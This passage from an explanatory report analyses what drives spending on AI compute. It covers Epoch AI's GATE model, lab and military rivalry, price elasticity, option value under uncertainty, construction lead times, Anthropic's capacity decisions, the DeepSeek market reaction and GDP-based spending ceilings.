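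The automation module converts effective compute into work. A larger training run enables AI to do a larger fraction of the economy's tasks, until it can do all of them. Extra inference compute can let AI do slightly harder tasks. The compute not used for training powers "digital workers", AI systems that do the automated tasks.

In the macroeconomic module, human and digital workers use machines, buildings and natural resources to produce the world's output. Their tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of labour in jobs that AI can't do limits what the rest of the economy can produce. Some of the output pays for more AI, which then helps produce further output.

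A single imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output people consume, how much goes to AI and other investment, and how to split compute between training and inference. It aims to maximise the well-being that a typical household gets from consumption over all future years, with later years counting for less. Unlike a company, it counts every benefit to everyone. In the basic version of the model, it also knows exactly how much compute full automation will take.

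With the default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, according to Potlogea and Ho. The planner spends this long before AI produces much because waiting would delay the gains from automation.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a shorter introduction to the model, gives a figure of about 20% of world output and calls it unrealistic. Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that GATE's outputs are not its own forecasts and that the numbers are less reliable than the general patterns.

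How a model represents AI's benefits affects even whether the share of output invested should rise or fall over time. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses DICE-AI, a model in which AI both automates tasks and speeds up innovation. If AI only automated tasks, the best share to invest would generally rise over time, because the benefits take time to build up. If it only sped up innovation, the best share would fall as new ideas became harder to find. With both effects, the share falls at first and rises later. GATE omits innovation outside AI hardware and software, yet its planner invests a very large share from the start.

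### Why don't investors spend $25 trillion?

Potlogea and Ho find the gap between the investment GATE recommends and actual investment puzzling because it implies that investors are passing up huge returns. Spending has risen since they wrote, but the gap remains. The $25 trillion that GATE's planner would invest is 34 times what the four hyperscalers expected to spend on all capital projects in 2026. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts US investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%.

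One possible reason is that companies don't receive all the benefits of their research, since competitors copy it. To test this, Potlogea and Ho made the planner act as if only a tenth of each research dollar had any effect. The planner's 2025 investment barely changed, so they concluded that this couldn't be the full explanation.

However, the test reduces only the return on research. The planner still buys chips and data centres as if it would receive everything they produce. A real company has to leave customers some of the value, or they won't buy, and competition makes it leave them more. If AI companies together could capture 20% of the benefits, and investment fell in proportion, the $25 trillion would become $5 trillion. That would remove most of the gap, though it would still be about seven times the hyperscalers' spending. This is only a rough guide, because investment in GATE might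 not fall in proportion.

Accounting for investors' doubts about whether full automation is possible reduces the planner's investment to about 15% of world output, or about $16 trillion. This is still more than 20 times the hyperscalers' budgets.

Investors may also expect governments to tax unusually high AI profits or restrict the use of AI. Assuming investment falls in proportion to expected returns, investors would have to expect to lose about 97% of their returns for this to explain the whole gap, which is hard to believe. They may also expect physical work to be expensive to automate. GATE assumes software can replace people in every task, but many jobs would require robots. Potlogea and Ho also mention psychological explanations, such as a tendency to assume the future will resemble the past, but these are difficult to test.

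A more basic problem is that nobody could build that much in a year. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $25 trillion would pay for about 660 gigawatts of data centres. US power stations together produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, by Epoch AI's calculation. GATE makes rapid construction more expensive, but its default penalty is evidently too small.

Such effects multiply, so no single one has to be very large. Three that each cut investment by a factor of just over three would together account for a 34-fold gap. Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main cause. They treat their result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do, but the evidence is weak because so many ordinary explanations could account for the gap.

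### How much spending would a small economic effect justify?

Potlogea and Ho report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years. On a GDP of about $30 trillion, a full 2% gain would be $600 billion a year by the tenth year. If the gain grew evenly, it would total $3.3 trillion over the decade, worth about $1.8 trillion today at a discount rate of 9%.

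World output is about three and a half times that of the United States, so the same percentage gain everywhere would be worth $6.4 trillion. If AI companies captured 20% of it, they could justify spending about $1.3 trillion over the decade. The four hyperscalers would spend that in less than two years at their 2026 rate. Not all of their spending is for AI, and some benefits would last beyond the tenth year. Even so, if Acemoglu is right, the gains from AI can't support the current level of investment for long.

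The estimate dates from before mid-2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then. Even if it holds, it doesn't strictly limit what AI companies can earn. When a firm replaces $50 of labour with $45 of AI, the AI company may gain $45 in revenue while GDP hardly changes. Much of that revenue would otherwise have been paid as wages, so private willingness to pay can be more or less than the gain to society.

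Banerjee and Wang model an extreme case in which local firms are willing to pay for AI partly because other firms have already bought it. Each firm either keeps a full team of specialists who work with AI or replaces part of the team with AI. Employees spend their wages locally, so each firm that cuts staff reduces the others' sales. As the market shrinks, more firms can no longer afford full teams, so they automate too. Under some conditions, every firm would earn more if they all kept their teams, but none can afford to rebuild its team alone. The result is theoretical, and whether local economies behave this way is an open question.

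### How does rivalry change the calculation?

AI labs face similar pressure from each other. In deciding whether to build a new model, a lab compares the cost with the extra profit the model would bring, but if it has a close competitor, it also has to consider the customers it would lose by not building it. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, open models that run on a consumer's own graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less, so a lab that stopped improving its models would soon be selling ones no better than those people could run at home.

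Suppose two labs each make $10 billion a year, and each can spend an extra $3 billion on compute. If only one spends it, that lab builds the better model and takes $5 billion of profit from the other. If both spend it, the models improve equally and no customers switch. The table shows each lab's profit after paying for the compute.

| | Lab B doesn't expand | Lab B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A doesn't expand** | A: $10 billion, B: $10 billion | A: $5 billion, B: $12 billion |
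| **Lab A expands** | A: $12 billion, B: $5 billion | A: $7 billion, B: $7 billion |

Lab A earns more by expanding, whatever Lab B does. If B holds back, A earns $12 billion by expanding and $10 billion otherwise. If B expands, A earns $7 billion by expanding and $5 billion otherwise. The same is true for B, so both expand, and each ends up $3 billion worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab would pay up to $5 billion for the extra compute, because that is the profit at stake, even though the two labs together gain nothing from it.

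The result depends on the market staying the same size. If better models attracted new customers worth $4 billion to each lab, each would make $11 billion after expanding, and the spending would pay for itself. Customers gain in either case because they get better models. Spending that looks wasteful to the labs may therefore benefit everyone else, and competition law generally prevents labs from agreeing to limit it.

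A military can put a price on only some of what it wants from AI. A system that can do the work of 1,000 analysts is worth what those analysts would cost, but an advantage over an adversary has no such price.

The amount a government will pay for an AI system can depend on whether its rival already has one. Suppose two countries are evenly matched in military AI. One of them would pay up to $30 billion for a system that put it ahead, and up to $50 billion for the same system if its rival already had it and the country needed it to catch up. If the system costs $20 billion and both countries buy it, they will have spent $40 billion between them and will still be evenly matched.

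Two rival militaries, unlike two labs, have no customers who benefit from their competition, but their governments can legally agree to limit it if each can check what the other is doing. The $30 billion and $50 billion estimates are much less certain than a lab's profit forecasts, because officials have to guess what the rival is building and how much it would matter in a war. If they overestimate the rival, they will be willing to pay more, just as they would if the threat were real.

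### Do falling prices increase total spending?

As AI gets cheaper, customers can spend less on the same work or buy more of it. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) defines *price elasticity* as the percentage increase in the quantity people buy for each 1% fall in price, for small changes. When the price falls, total spending rises if elasticity is above 1, stays the same if it is exactly 1, and drops if it is below 1. The paper predicts an elasticity above 1 for AI inference because lower prices make new uses worthwhile.

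Small differences in elasticity have a large effect on spending when prices fall as fast as they have for AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five AI benchmarks has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The table shows how spending changes after such a fall if elasticity is constant.

| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
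|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.6 | × 0.28 |
| 1 | × 13 | × 1 |
| 1.2 | × 22 | × 1.7 |
| 1.5 | × 47 | × 3.6 |

The 13-fold rate is an average over very different cases. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. Other studies cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) found yearly falls ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and performance level.

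Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the price of AI work fell 13-fold while Anthropic's spending rose 4-fold, the quantity bought rose 52-fold, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 1.4.

These figures probably overstate elasticity, which measures the response to price alone. The models became more capable over the same period, so customers would have bought more even at constant prices. The labs also use much of their compute for research. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, but better models could explain that too.

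Evidence from customers' choices is mixed. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. It found that demand was inelastic overall, since many customers kept paying for expensive models they considered better. But some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total token consumption rose sharply. Because the study mostly compares different models, and expensive models are usually better, its results don't show how much more customers would buy if the price of the same model fell.

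When AI gets cheaper, customers often move to a better model instead of saving money. *The Price of Progress* reports that the price of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year while the price of a fixed level of performance fell. So spending on last year's capabilities could be shrinking while total spending grows, and a lab can collect the extra money only if it has a newer model to sell.

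Falling prices also make it harder to recover the cost of each model. The lab in the first example earned a margin of $2 per million tokens on 2 trillion tokens a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If competition shrinks that margin 13-fold a year while usage stays the same, the lab will earn about $570 million over the model's life, less than the $1 billion it spent on training. To recover that cost, it needs either much faster growth in usage or a better model it can sell at a higher price, and training a better model takes more frontier compute.

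## How does uncertainty about AI progress change spending?

Nobody knows how capable AI will be in three years, but a lab that wants a large new data centre by then has to order it soon. Two labs that expect the same benefit on average may still order very different amounts of compute, because one can more easily wait, back out or survive a mistake.

### Spending that a buyer can't undo

The economists Dixit and Pindyck wrote a standard book on this problem in the 1990s. They start from the idea that a company usually can't get its money back once it has built something, but it can often delay building. Delay lets the company learn more before it decides. The value of keeping the decision open is called *option value*, and a company gives it up when it commits.

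Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the company loses a year's sales. The usual rule of investing whenever expected returns exceed the cost therefore gives the wrong answer. Building now would be better only if the factory cost less than $642.

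The same reasoning applies to a lab with an uncertain project. Suppose the project costs $100 million and has a 60% chance of earning $220 million and a 40% chance of earning nothing. The lab could spend the first $10 million on a pilot that reveals the outcome before deciding whether to spend the other $90 million.

| Choice | Calculation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 0.6 × $220 million − $100 million | $32 million |
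| Pilot first | 0.6 × ($220 million − $90 million) − $10 million | $68 million |

The pilot is worth $36 million more because it saves the lab $90 million in the 40% of cases where the project would fail.

But a rival may win customers during the pilot. If the delay costs the lab 10% of the prize, piloting first is worth $55 million. If it costs 40%, piloting is worth only $15 million, which is less than committing now. The two choices are worth the same when the lab loses about 27% of the prize ($36 million ÷ $132 million). Pindyck makes a similar exception for companies that must invest quickly to keep a competitor out. A lab in a close race may therefore commit billions of dollars early without being confident that they will pay off.

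Compute is easier to reuse than a widget factory. A lab that attracts fewer customers than it expected can use the spare chips for research or rent them out. Other labs will probably take its servers at a good price if only its own model has failed, but it will probably get little for them if customers have lost interest in AI generally, because every lab will have spare servers at once. Pindyck points out that a steel company likewise gains little by selling a plant when demand for steel has fallen, because other steel companies don't want it either.

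A buyer can also pay for the right to back out. Suppose a lab can rent a cluster for three years at $10 billion a year, or at $13 billion a year with the right to leave after the first year. The fixed contract costs $30 billion whatever happens. The flexible one costs $13 billion if demand disappears and $39 billion if it lasts. With a 60% chance that demand lasts, the flexible contract costs $28.6 billion on average, so it is cheaper despite the 30% premium. The fixed contract becomes cheaper once the chance exceeds about 65%.

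Uncertainty about AI progress may be part of why Anthropic accepted a high yearly price from SpaceXAI for capacity that it can give up on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI bears the remaining risk, because it will have to find another customer if Anthropic leaves.

### When wider uncertainty raises spending

Uncertainty doesn't always make a buyer spend less. In the table below, the prize is worth $132 million on average in every row, but it becomes larger and less likely from one row to the next. The project still costs $100 million, including $10 million for the pilot.

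| Prize | Chance of winning it | Gain from committing now | Gain from piloting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $132 million | 100% | $32 million | $32 million |
| $220 million | 60% | $32 million | $68 million |
| $440 million | 30% | $32 million | $95 million |
| $1,320 million | 10% | $32 million | $113 million |

The lab loses at most $10 million if the pilot fails, but it keeps the whole gain if the pilot succeeds. So the pilot becomes more valuable as the possible outcomes spread out, while the value of committing stays the same.

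A pilot can make sense even for a project that would lose money on average. A $100 million project with a 5% chance of earning $1 billion returns $50 million on average, so no lab should commit to it outright. But if the first $10 million funds a pilot that reveals the outcome, the lab can stop when the result is bad, and the opportunity is worth $35.5 million on average.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) proves a more general version of this result for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. Wider uncertainty about future models raises the value of piloting and of waiting, but not of deploying now. Piloting is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

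Tewari also shows that faster progress can delay full deployment. Suppose a company that waits has an 80% chance of later finding AI worth deploying, while a system it installs today could capture only 30% of any improvement in models. Leaving aside what the company learns from using the system, each extra dollar of expected improvement adds 80 cents to the value of waiting and 30 cents to the value of deploying now, so better news about future models makes the company more inclined to wait. A system that could easily switch to new models would capture more of the improvement, which might reverse the result.

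Tewari works at a venture capital firm. The model leaves out competition, so it makes waiting look more attractive than it often is. Still, it suggests one reason labs find their sales hard to predict. Many customers may spend little for a year while they test AI, then increase their spending sharply or stop.

Evidence from other industries fits the distinction between experiments and large commitments. Wright's *Firm Investment and the Term Structure of Uncertainty* compares companies' uncertainty about the next year with their uncertainty about the next 30 days. When one-year uncertainty is one standard deviation higher relative to 30-day uncertainty, capital investment in the next quarter is lower by about 3% of its average rate. Research and development spending tends to rise with uncertainty. These are correlations, and the difference in capital investment is small.

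Uncertainty also affects who will provide the money. Suppose a company owes lenders $100 billion next year. If it will certainly be worth $120 billion, the lenders get $100 billion and the shareholders get the other $20 billion. If it has an even chance of being worth $240 billion or nothing, its average value is still $120 billion, but the lenders can expect only $50 billion, because they never get more than they are owed. The shareholders can expect the other $70 billion, because they keep everything above the debt and can't lose more than their stake.

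Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, found that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, companies whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI rose in value on the stock market, but lenders charged them more interest. The increase was nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. The study covers companies whose workers AI might affect, rather than companies that build AI. If the same logic holds for AI labs, uncertainty makes it easier for them to sell shares and harder to borrow. That would fit Anthropic's financing in 2026, when it raised a record sum from shareholders while its notes to Broadcom carried 9% interest.

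### Uncertainty in the GATE model

In Epoch AI's GATE model, a planner decides how much of the world's output to invest in AI. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how much work each larger training run will automate. The planner then assigns probabilities to several possible paths, which all start out the same. One continues to full automation, while each of the others levels off when AI can do some smaller share of tasks.

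The planner learns which path is right by training larger models. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that automation will stall at 30% of tasks, a 25% chance that it will stall at 60%, and a 25% chance that it won't stall. Once a model can do more than 30% of tasks, the planner rules out the first path and raises the probability of the other two to 50% each. It then revises its spending plan. It also anticipates this learning when it decides how much to spend at the start.

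The planner in GATE has a reason to keep spending even when it is unsure whether automation will continue, because only a larger training run can show whether it will. It would learn nothing by waiting, unlike the company in Pindyck's example, which learns next year's widget price whether or not it builds anything.

Potlogea and Ho gave the planner an even chance that automation would stall at 30% of tasks and added an "R&D wedge" of 10, which makes research spending a tenth as effective. Together, these changes cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The wedge had barely changed investment by itself, so most of the drop probably came from the uncertainty.

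In this model, a 50% chance that AI stalls at 30% of tasks cuts investment by less than 40%, because the world economy can still grow by more than 20% a year in the default simulations with only that share of tasks automated. An investor who feared that AI would stall near its present abilities would presumably cut spending much more.

The setting is also biased towards optimism. In *GATE*, the true path always leads to full automation, and the planner's doubts can only delay it. The model can't show what happens if AI stalls and investors discover they have built too much.

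### Scaling up in steps

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in labs' compute would soon slow, partly because investors would want to see results before paying for the next increase. As an example, it cited OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chipmakers met with disbelief.

A lab that wants a thousand times as much compute can buy it all at once or in tenfold steps. Suppose the final cluster costs $1 trillion. A lab that first builds clusters for $10 billion and $100 billion spends 11% more in total, even if it can't reuse the earlier equipment. But it can stop after spending $10 billion or $110 billion if the results are disappointing. Building in steps takes longer, since the lab has to build each cluster, train a model and sell it before it knows whether to continue.

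Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to get compute at each scale.

| What the buyer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
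| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times.

The delay reaches five years because the extra time at each step adds up. Epoch AI describes its adjustment only in words, but a simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. If each 2.2-fold step used to take a year, and a tenfold increase adds a year, the first step takes about 0.34 years longer than it used to, the second 0.68 years longer, and so on.

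| Compute stock | Date on the old trend | Date with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 2026 | early 2026 to 2027 |
| $73 billion | 2027 | about 2028 |
| $160 billion | 2028 | about 2030 |
| $351 billion | 2029 | about 2032 |
| $773 billion | 2030 | about 2035 |

Epoch AI had several doubts about its own argument. Investors might not have to wait for a finished product if tests of AI systems became better at predicting economic value. Builders might also work faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically took one to two years. A government that treated AI as an emergency could pay for similar speed elsewhere. Companies could apply for permits before they had funding, and robots might eventually speed up construction. On the other hand, Epoch AI may have missed some causes of delay, such as a shortage of trained workers.

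The size of the effect is uncertain too. The main forecast adds a year for each tenfold increase, but when discussing its doubts, Epoch AI gives 8 months as the estimate and 4 months as a plausible alternative. In the simple calculation above, using 8 months would move the trillion-dollar cluster to about 2033, and using 4 months would move it to about 2032.

The forecast is also about a lab's total compute, not its largest training run. Epoch AI thought labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold annually for another year or two by using a larger share of their total compute for training.

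### Has spending slowed since the forecast?

So far, spending growth has sped up. Epoch AI based its 2.2-fold annual growth rate on OpenAI's yearly compute spending, which it put at about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. Another year of growth at that rate would have brought spending to about $29 billion. OpenAI instead expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026, nearly four times the mid-2025 figure, though the two figures may not cover the same costs.

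The hyperscalers' spending has not slowed either. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That quarter's spending was also 84% of their total for 2024, which was therefore about $250 billion. They plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, which implies average growth of 71% a year since 2024. The third quarter's year-on-year growth was higher than that average.

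This is only a loose test, because the hyperscalers' budgets include much that isn't for AI labs, and higher prices for chips and rented capacity can raise spending without adding as much compute. The forecast also barely departs from the old trend in its first year. By 2028, the old trend and the delayed path would differ by about two years, which should be much easier to see.

Even so, the first year casts doubt on Epoch AI's assumption that buyers would wait for the results of each step before paying for the next. Long lead times also make waiting more expensive, because a lab that waits for proof of demand and then needs two years to build may lose far more than 27% of the prize. Labs and hyperscalers have responded by ordering further ahead and letting the steps overlap, which is why Anthropic already has obligations stretching to 2045. The overlap keeps compute growing but gives up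 much of the protection that the steps were supposed to provide.

Lead times still limit what buyers can get. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast because capacity it had planned to rent was arriving late, and Anthropic was short of compute for part of the year. These cases support Epoch AI's point about physical delays better than its point about cautious investors.

### How a lab decides how much to order

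In December 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called deciding how much to spend on compute a "real dilemma", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). He said data centres can take years to set up and nobody knows how quickly AI's economic value will grow.

Amodei argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a lab should buy enough compute for hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue, and accept that it might have to turn some customers away, because buying more could bankrupt it if growth slowed. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match, but it would go bankrupt if revenue came to only $800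 billion. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027, and the shortfall would be $750 billion a year.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that this caution didn't fit Amodei's prediction that AI would match a "country of geniuses" within one to three years. Patel thought an AI that could do most of the world's paid work would justify trillions of dollars of compute. Amodei replied that even if he was right about the technology, being wrong about the date by a year would destroy the company. Patel also argued that $1 trillion of compute would be worth far more than $300 billion if a competitor had bought $1 trillion. Amodei accepted there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

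Patel's argument is strongest if a lead in AI is permanent, since a lab that falls behind would then lose most of the gains, while Amodei's is strongest if a lab can catch up later. Amodei also thinks extra research compute brings diminishing returns. A lab that raised research from 50% to 70% of its compute could train a model only 1.4 times as large.

Amodei used a simple model to explain why a lab's profit depends mostly on how well it predicts demand. In it, a lab buys $100 billion of compute for the year and plans to use half for customers and half for research. Each dollar of compute that serves customers brings in $3 of revenue. The first and third rows below apply the same ratio to lower and higher demand.

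| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

A lab that overestimates demand loses money but has more compute for research, which may help it build a better model. If it underestimates demand, it makes a large profit but has less compute for its next model. These offsetting effects make small mistakes in either direction less serious. They don't help much with a large mistake, because the lab has to pay for the compute before a better model can earn anything.

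In the months after the interview, Anthropic turned out to have ordered too little compute. Amodei told its developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). That rate triples demand in a quarter, whereas tenfold annual growth raises it by 78%, so after three months demand was about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for.

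Anthropic reacted by renting capacity from its rival SpaceX, paying extra for other short-notice capacity, and signing more long-term contracts. This is fairly clear evidence that good news about demand increases a lab's spending. The mistake was expensive but easily survivable, as Amodei had intended. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) warns that a shortage may also drive users to competitors, including Chinese ones, by making service slow or unreliable.

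### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to reduce the need for compute. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model. DeepSeek also reported that training the underlying model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, and a later paper put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000. Outside analysts doubted that these figures reflected the full cost.

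After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, investors concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Shares in some large buyers of chips rose, with Meta up 1.9% and Amazon up 0.2%. This is consistent with investors expecting cheaper training to hurt the sellers of compute and help its buyers.

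Demand rose instead of falling as expected. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. People used more AI because models were cheaper, and newer models used more tokens for each task. Some of Nvidia's sales early in that period probably came from orders placed before R1, but those orders can't explain more than a year of growth.

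Taboga compares this with the release of Kimi K3 by another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, in July 2026. K3 was also close to the best models, but Moonshot AI charged about as much as its American competitors. Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%. Shares in other Chinese labs fell the most, with Zhipu AI (Z.ai) down 35% and MiniMax down 17%. Investors seem to have treated K3 as a new competitor rather than as evidence that AI needed less compute. Within days, Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

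The causes of these price changes are uncertain. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. But the DeepSeek episode shows that a fall in chipmakers' share prices can be a poor guide to what their customers will spend.

### How much budgets changed during 2026

The hyperscalers' own forecasts show more directly how buyers responded to events. Fitzgerald tracked their forecasts for 2026 capital spending through the year.

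| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion | $130 billion to $145 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |

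The midpoints rose by about 11% over the year, excluding Microsoft, whose January figure is only an estimate. This is modest given that Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters.

Uncertainty may be one reason for the modest response. *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics* (Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen, 2007) studied how manufacturing companies changed their investment when demand for their products changed. The first-year response was typically half as large when uncertainty was high (the top quarter of the range) as when it was low (the bottom quarter). Companies facing high uncertainty are slower both to expand and to cut back.

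A simpler explanation is that the hyperscalers couldn't have spent much more in 2026, because chips and data centres have long lead times. If so, the good news of 2026 should mainly raise later budgets. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' total will probably reach $1 trillion, about 37% more than in 2026.

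### Bankruptcy and surprise

Uncertainty can make a company buy less compute than the average outcome would justify. A hypothetical lab is worth $100 billion to its owners, including $25 billion in cash. It is considering an order with a 60% chance of a $50 billion profit and a 40% chance of a $30 billion loss, for an average gain of $18 billion. If the lab can't borrow, the loss would bankrupt it, and its owners would lose the full $100 billion. The order would then cost them $10 billion on average (0.6 × $50 billion − 0.4 × $100 billion), so they should refuse it.

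With $40 billion in cash, the same lab would survive the loss and should place the order. A hyperscaler with a profitable older business can therefore accept risks that an independent lab can't, even if both expect the same from AI. Owners with little left to lose may also gamble, like the indebted company's shareholders in the earlier example.

A military that buys a cluster it turns out not to need wastes taxpayers' money, but it won't go bankrupt as a company might. Its worst outcome is having no compute with which to respond when a rival gains a dangerous capability. Uncertainty about AI progress makes that outcome more likely, so it can raise the amount a military should pay for compute, much as a higher risk of fire raises the amount a homeowner should pay for insurance.

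The Pentagon's proposed $46 billion AI Arsenal, for example, would cost $9.2 billion a year if spread over five years, before electricity and staff. If the yearly chance of a surprise in which the compute mattered were 2%, the programme would have to prevent $460 billion of harm each time to justify its cost as insurance alone. At a 10% chance, it would have to prevent $92 billion. Nobody can estimate these chances well, and officials who want a larger budget have a reason to exaggerate them.

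Waiting for clearer evidence is also riskier for a military than for a company, because the Pentagon would need about three and a half years to get new money from Congress and build a large data centre. A rival could gain much of its advantage in that time.

A military could reduce this delay without paying for everything now. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. If the Pentagon's costs divide the same way, it could prepare the buildings, power and security approvals for about $16 billion and wait to spend the other $30 billion until it knew more. Epoch AI estimates that buying chips takes about six months, and chips bought later would also be better. But other buyers might want the same chips in a crisis, so the military would need a contract that gave it priority.

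## Does economic growth raise what buyers can pay?

Spending on compute can grow because the economy grows or because compute takes a larger share of it. So far the share has mattered far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020. They passed $400 billion in 2025 and should spend over $800 billion in 2026, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). US GDP in current dollars grew by a little over half from 2020 to 2026. If the five companies' spending had grown only as fast as GDP, it would be about $150 billion in 2026.

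### When does growth start to matter?

Spending can't rise forever as a share of GDP, so forecasters often assume a *spending ceiling*, the most anyone would spend on one project. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress capped spending on a single training run at 1% of US GDP, which is about $305 billion on a GDP of $30.5 trillion.

Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion today and its cost grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues estimated. If GDP grows at a rate *g*, the run reaches the ceiling after *t* years, where

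*t = ln 305 ÷ ln(2.4 ÷ (1 + g))*

| GDP growth | Ceiling binds after | Cost of the run at that point | Spending then doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 years | $305 billion | never |
| 3% | 6.8 years | $372 billion | 23 years |
| 20% | 8.3 years | $1.4 trillion | 4 years |

Ordinary growth hardly changes when the cost of a training run reaches the ceiling of 1% of the economy. With growth of 3% a year, the economy is only 22% larger by then, while the run's share of it has risen 305-fold from 0.003%. Even growth of 20% a year, far faster than any rich country has sustained, delays that date by only a year and a half.

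Other assumptions affect the date more. With 3% GDP growth, the cost of a run reaches the ceiling after 4.7 years if it grows 3.5-fold a year, and after 8.6 years if it doubles each year. Raising the ceiling to 2% of GDP adds ten months. Updating the GDP figure adds about six weeks, since 1% of US GDP is now closer to $336 billion.

Economic growth matters much more once spending reaches the ceiling, because spending can then rise only as fast as GDP. If computing power per dollar keeps improving 1.43-fold a year, the compute in the largest run then takes about six years to grow tenfold with 3% GDP growth, and a little over four years with 20% growth. Before spending reaches the ceiling, the same increase takes less than two years.

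How much a ceiling restricts spending also depends on which cost it limits. In the earlier worked example, buying the cluster cost 13 times as much as the amortised cost of one 100-day run. At that ratio, a run with an amortised cost of $305 billion would need a $4 trillion cluster. That is about 40% of the $10.3 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh expects US data-centre projects to require over 2025–2032, which would itself be a larger investment boom, relative to GDP, than the railways were. A 1% ceiling on amortised cost is therefore very loose, and buyers might well run short of capital before reaching it.

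### How AI could pay for more AI

AI might itself cause economic growth of 20% a year, which would be a strange assumption if AI had no effect on the economy. In Epoch AI's GATE model, compute automates work, automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute. *GATE* describes how automation makes further AI investment more rewarding and how a larger economy has more resources to invest.

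A simple calculation gives the strength of the second link. If AI's share of output stays constant, and equipment never wears out, then each year

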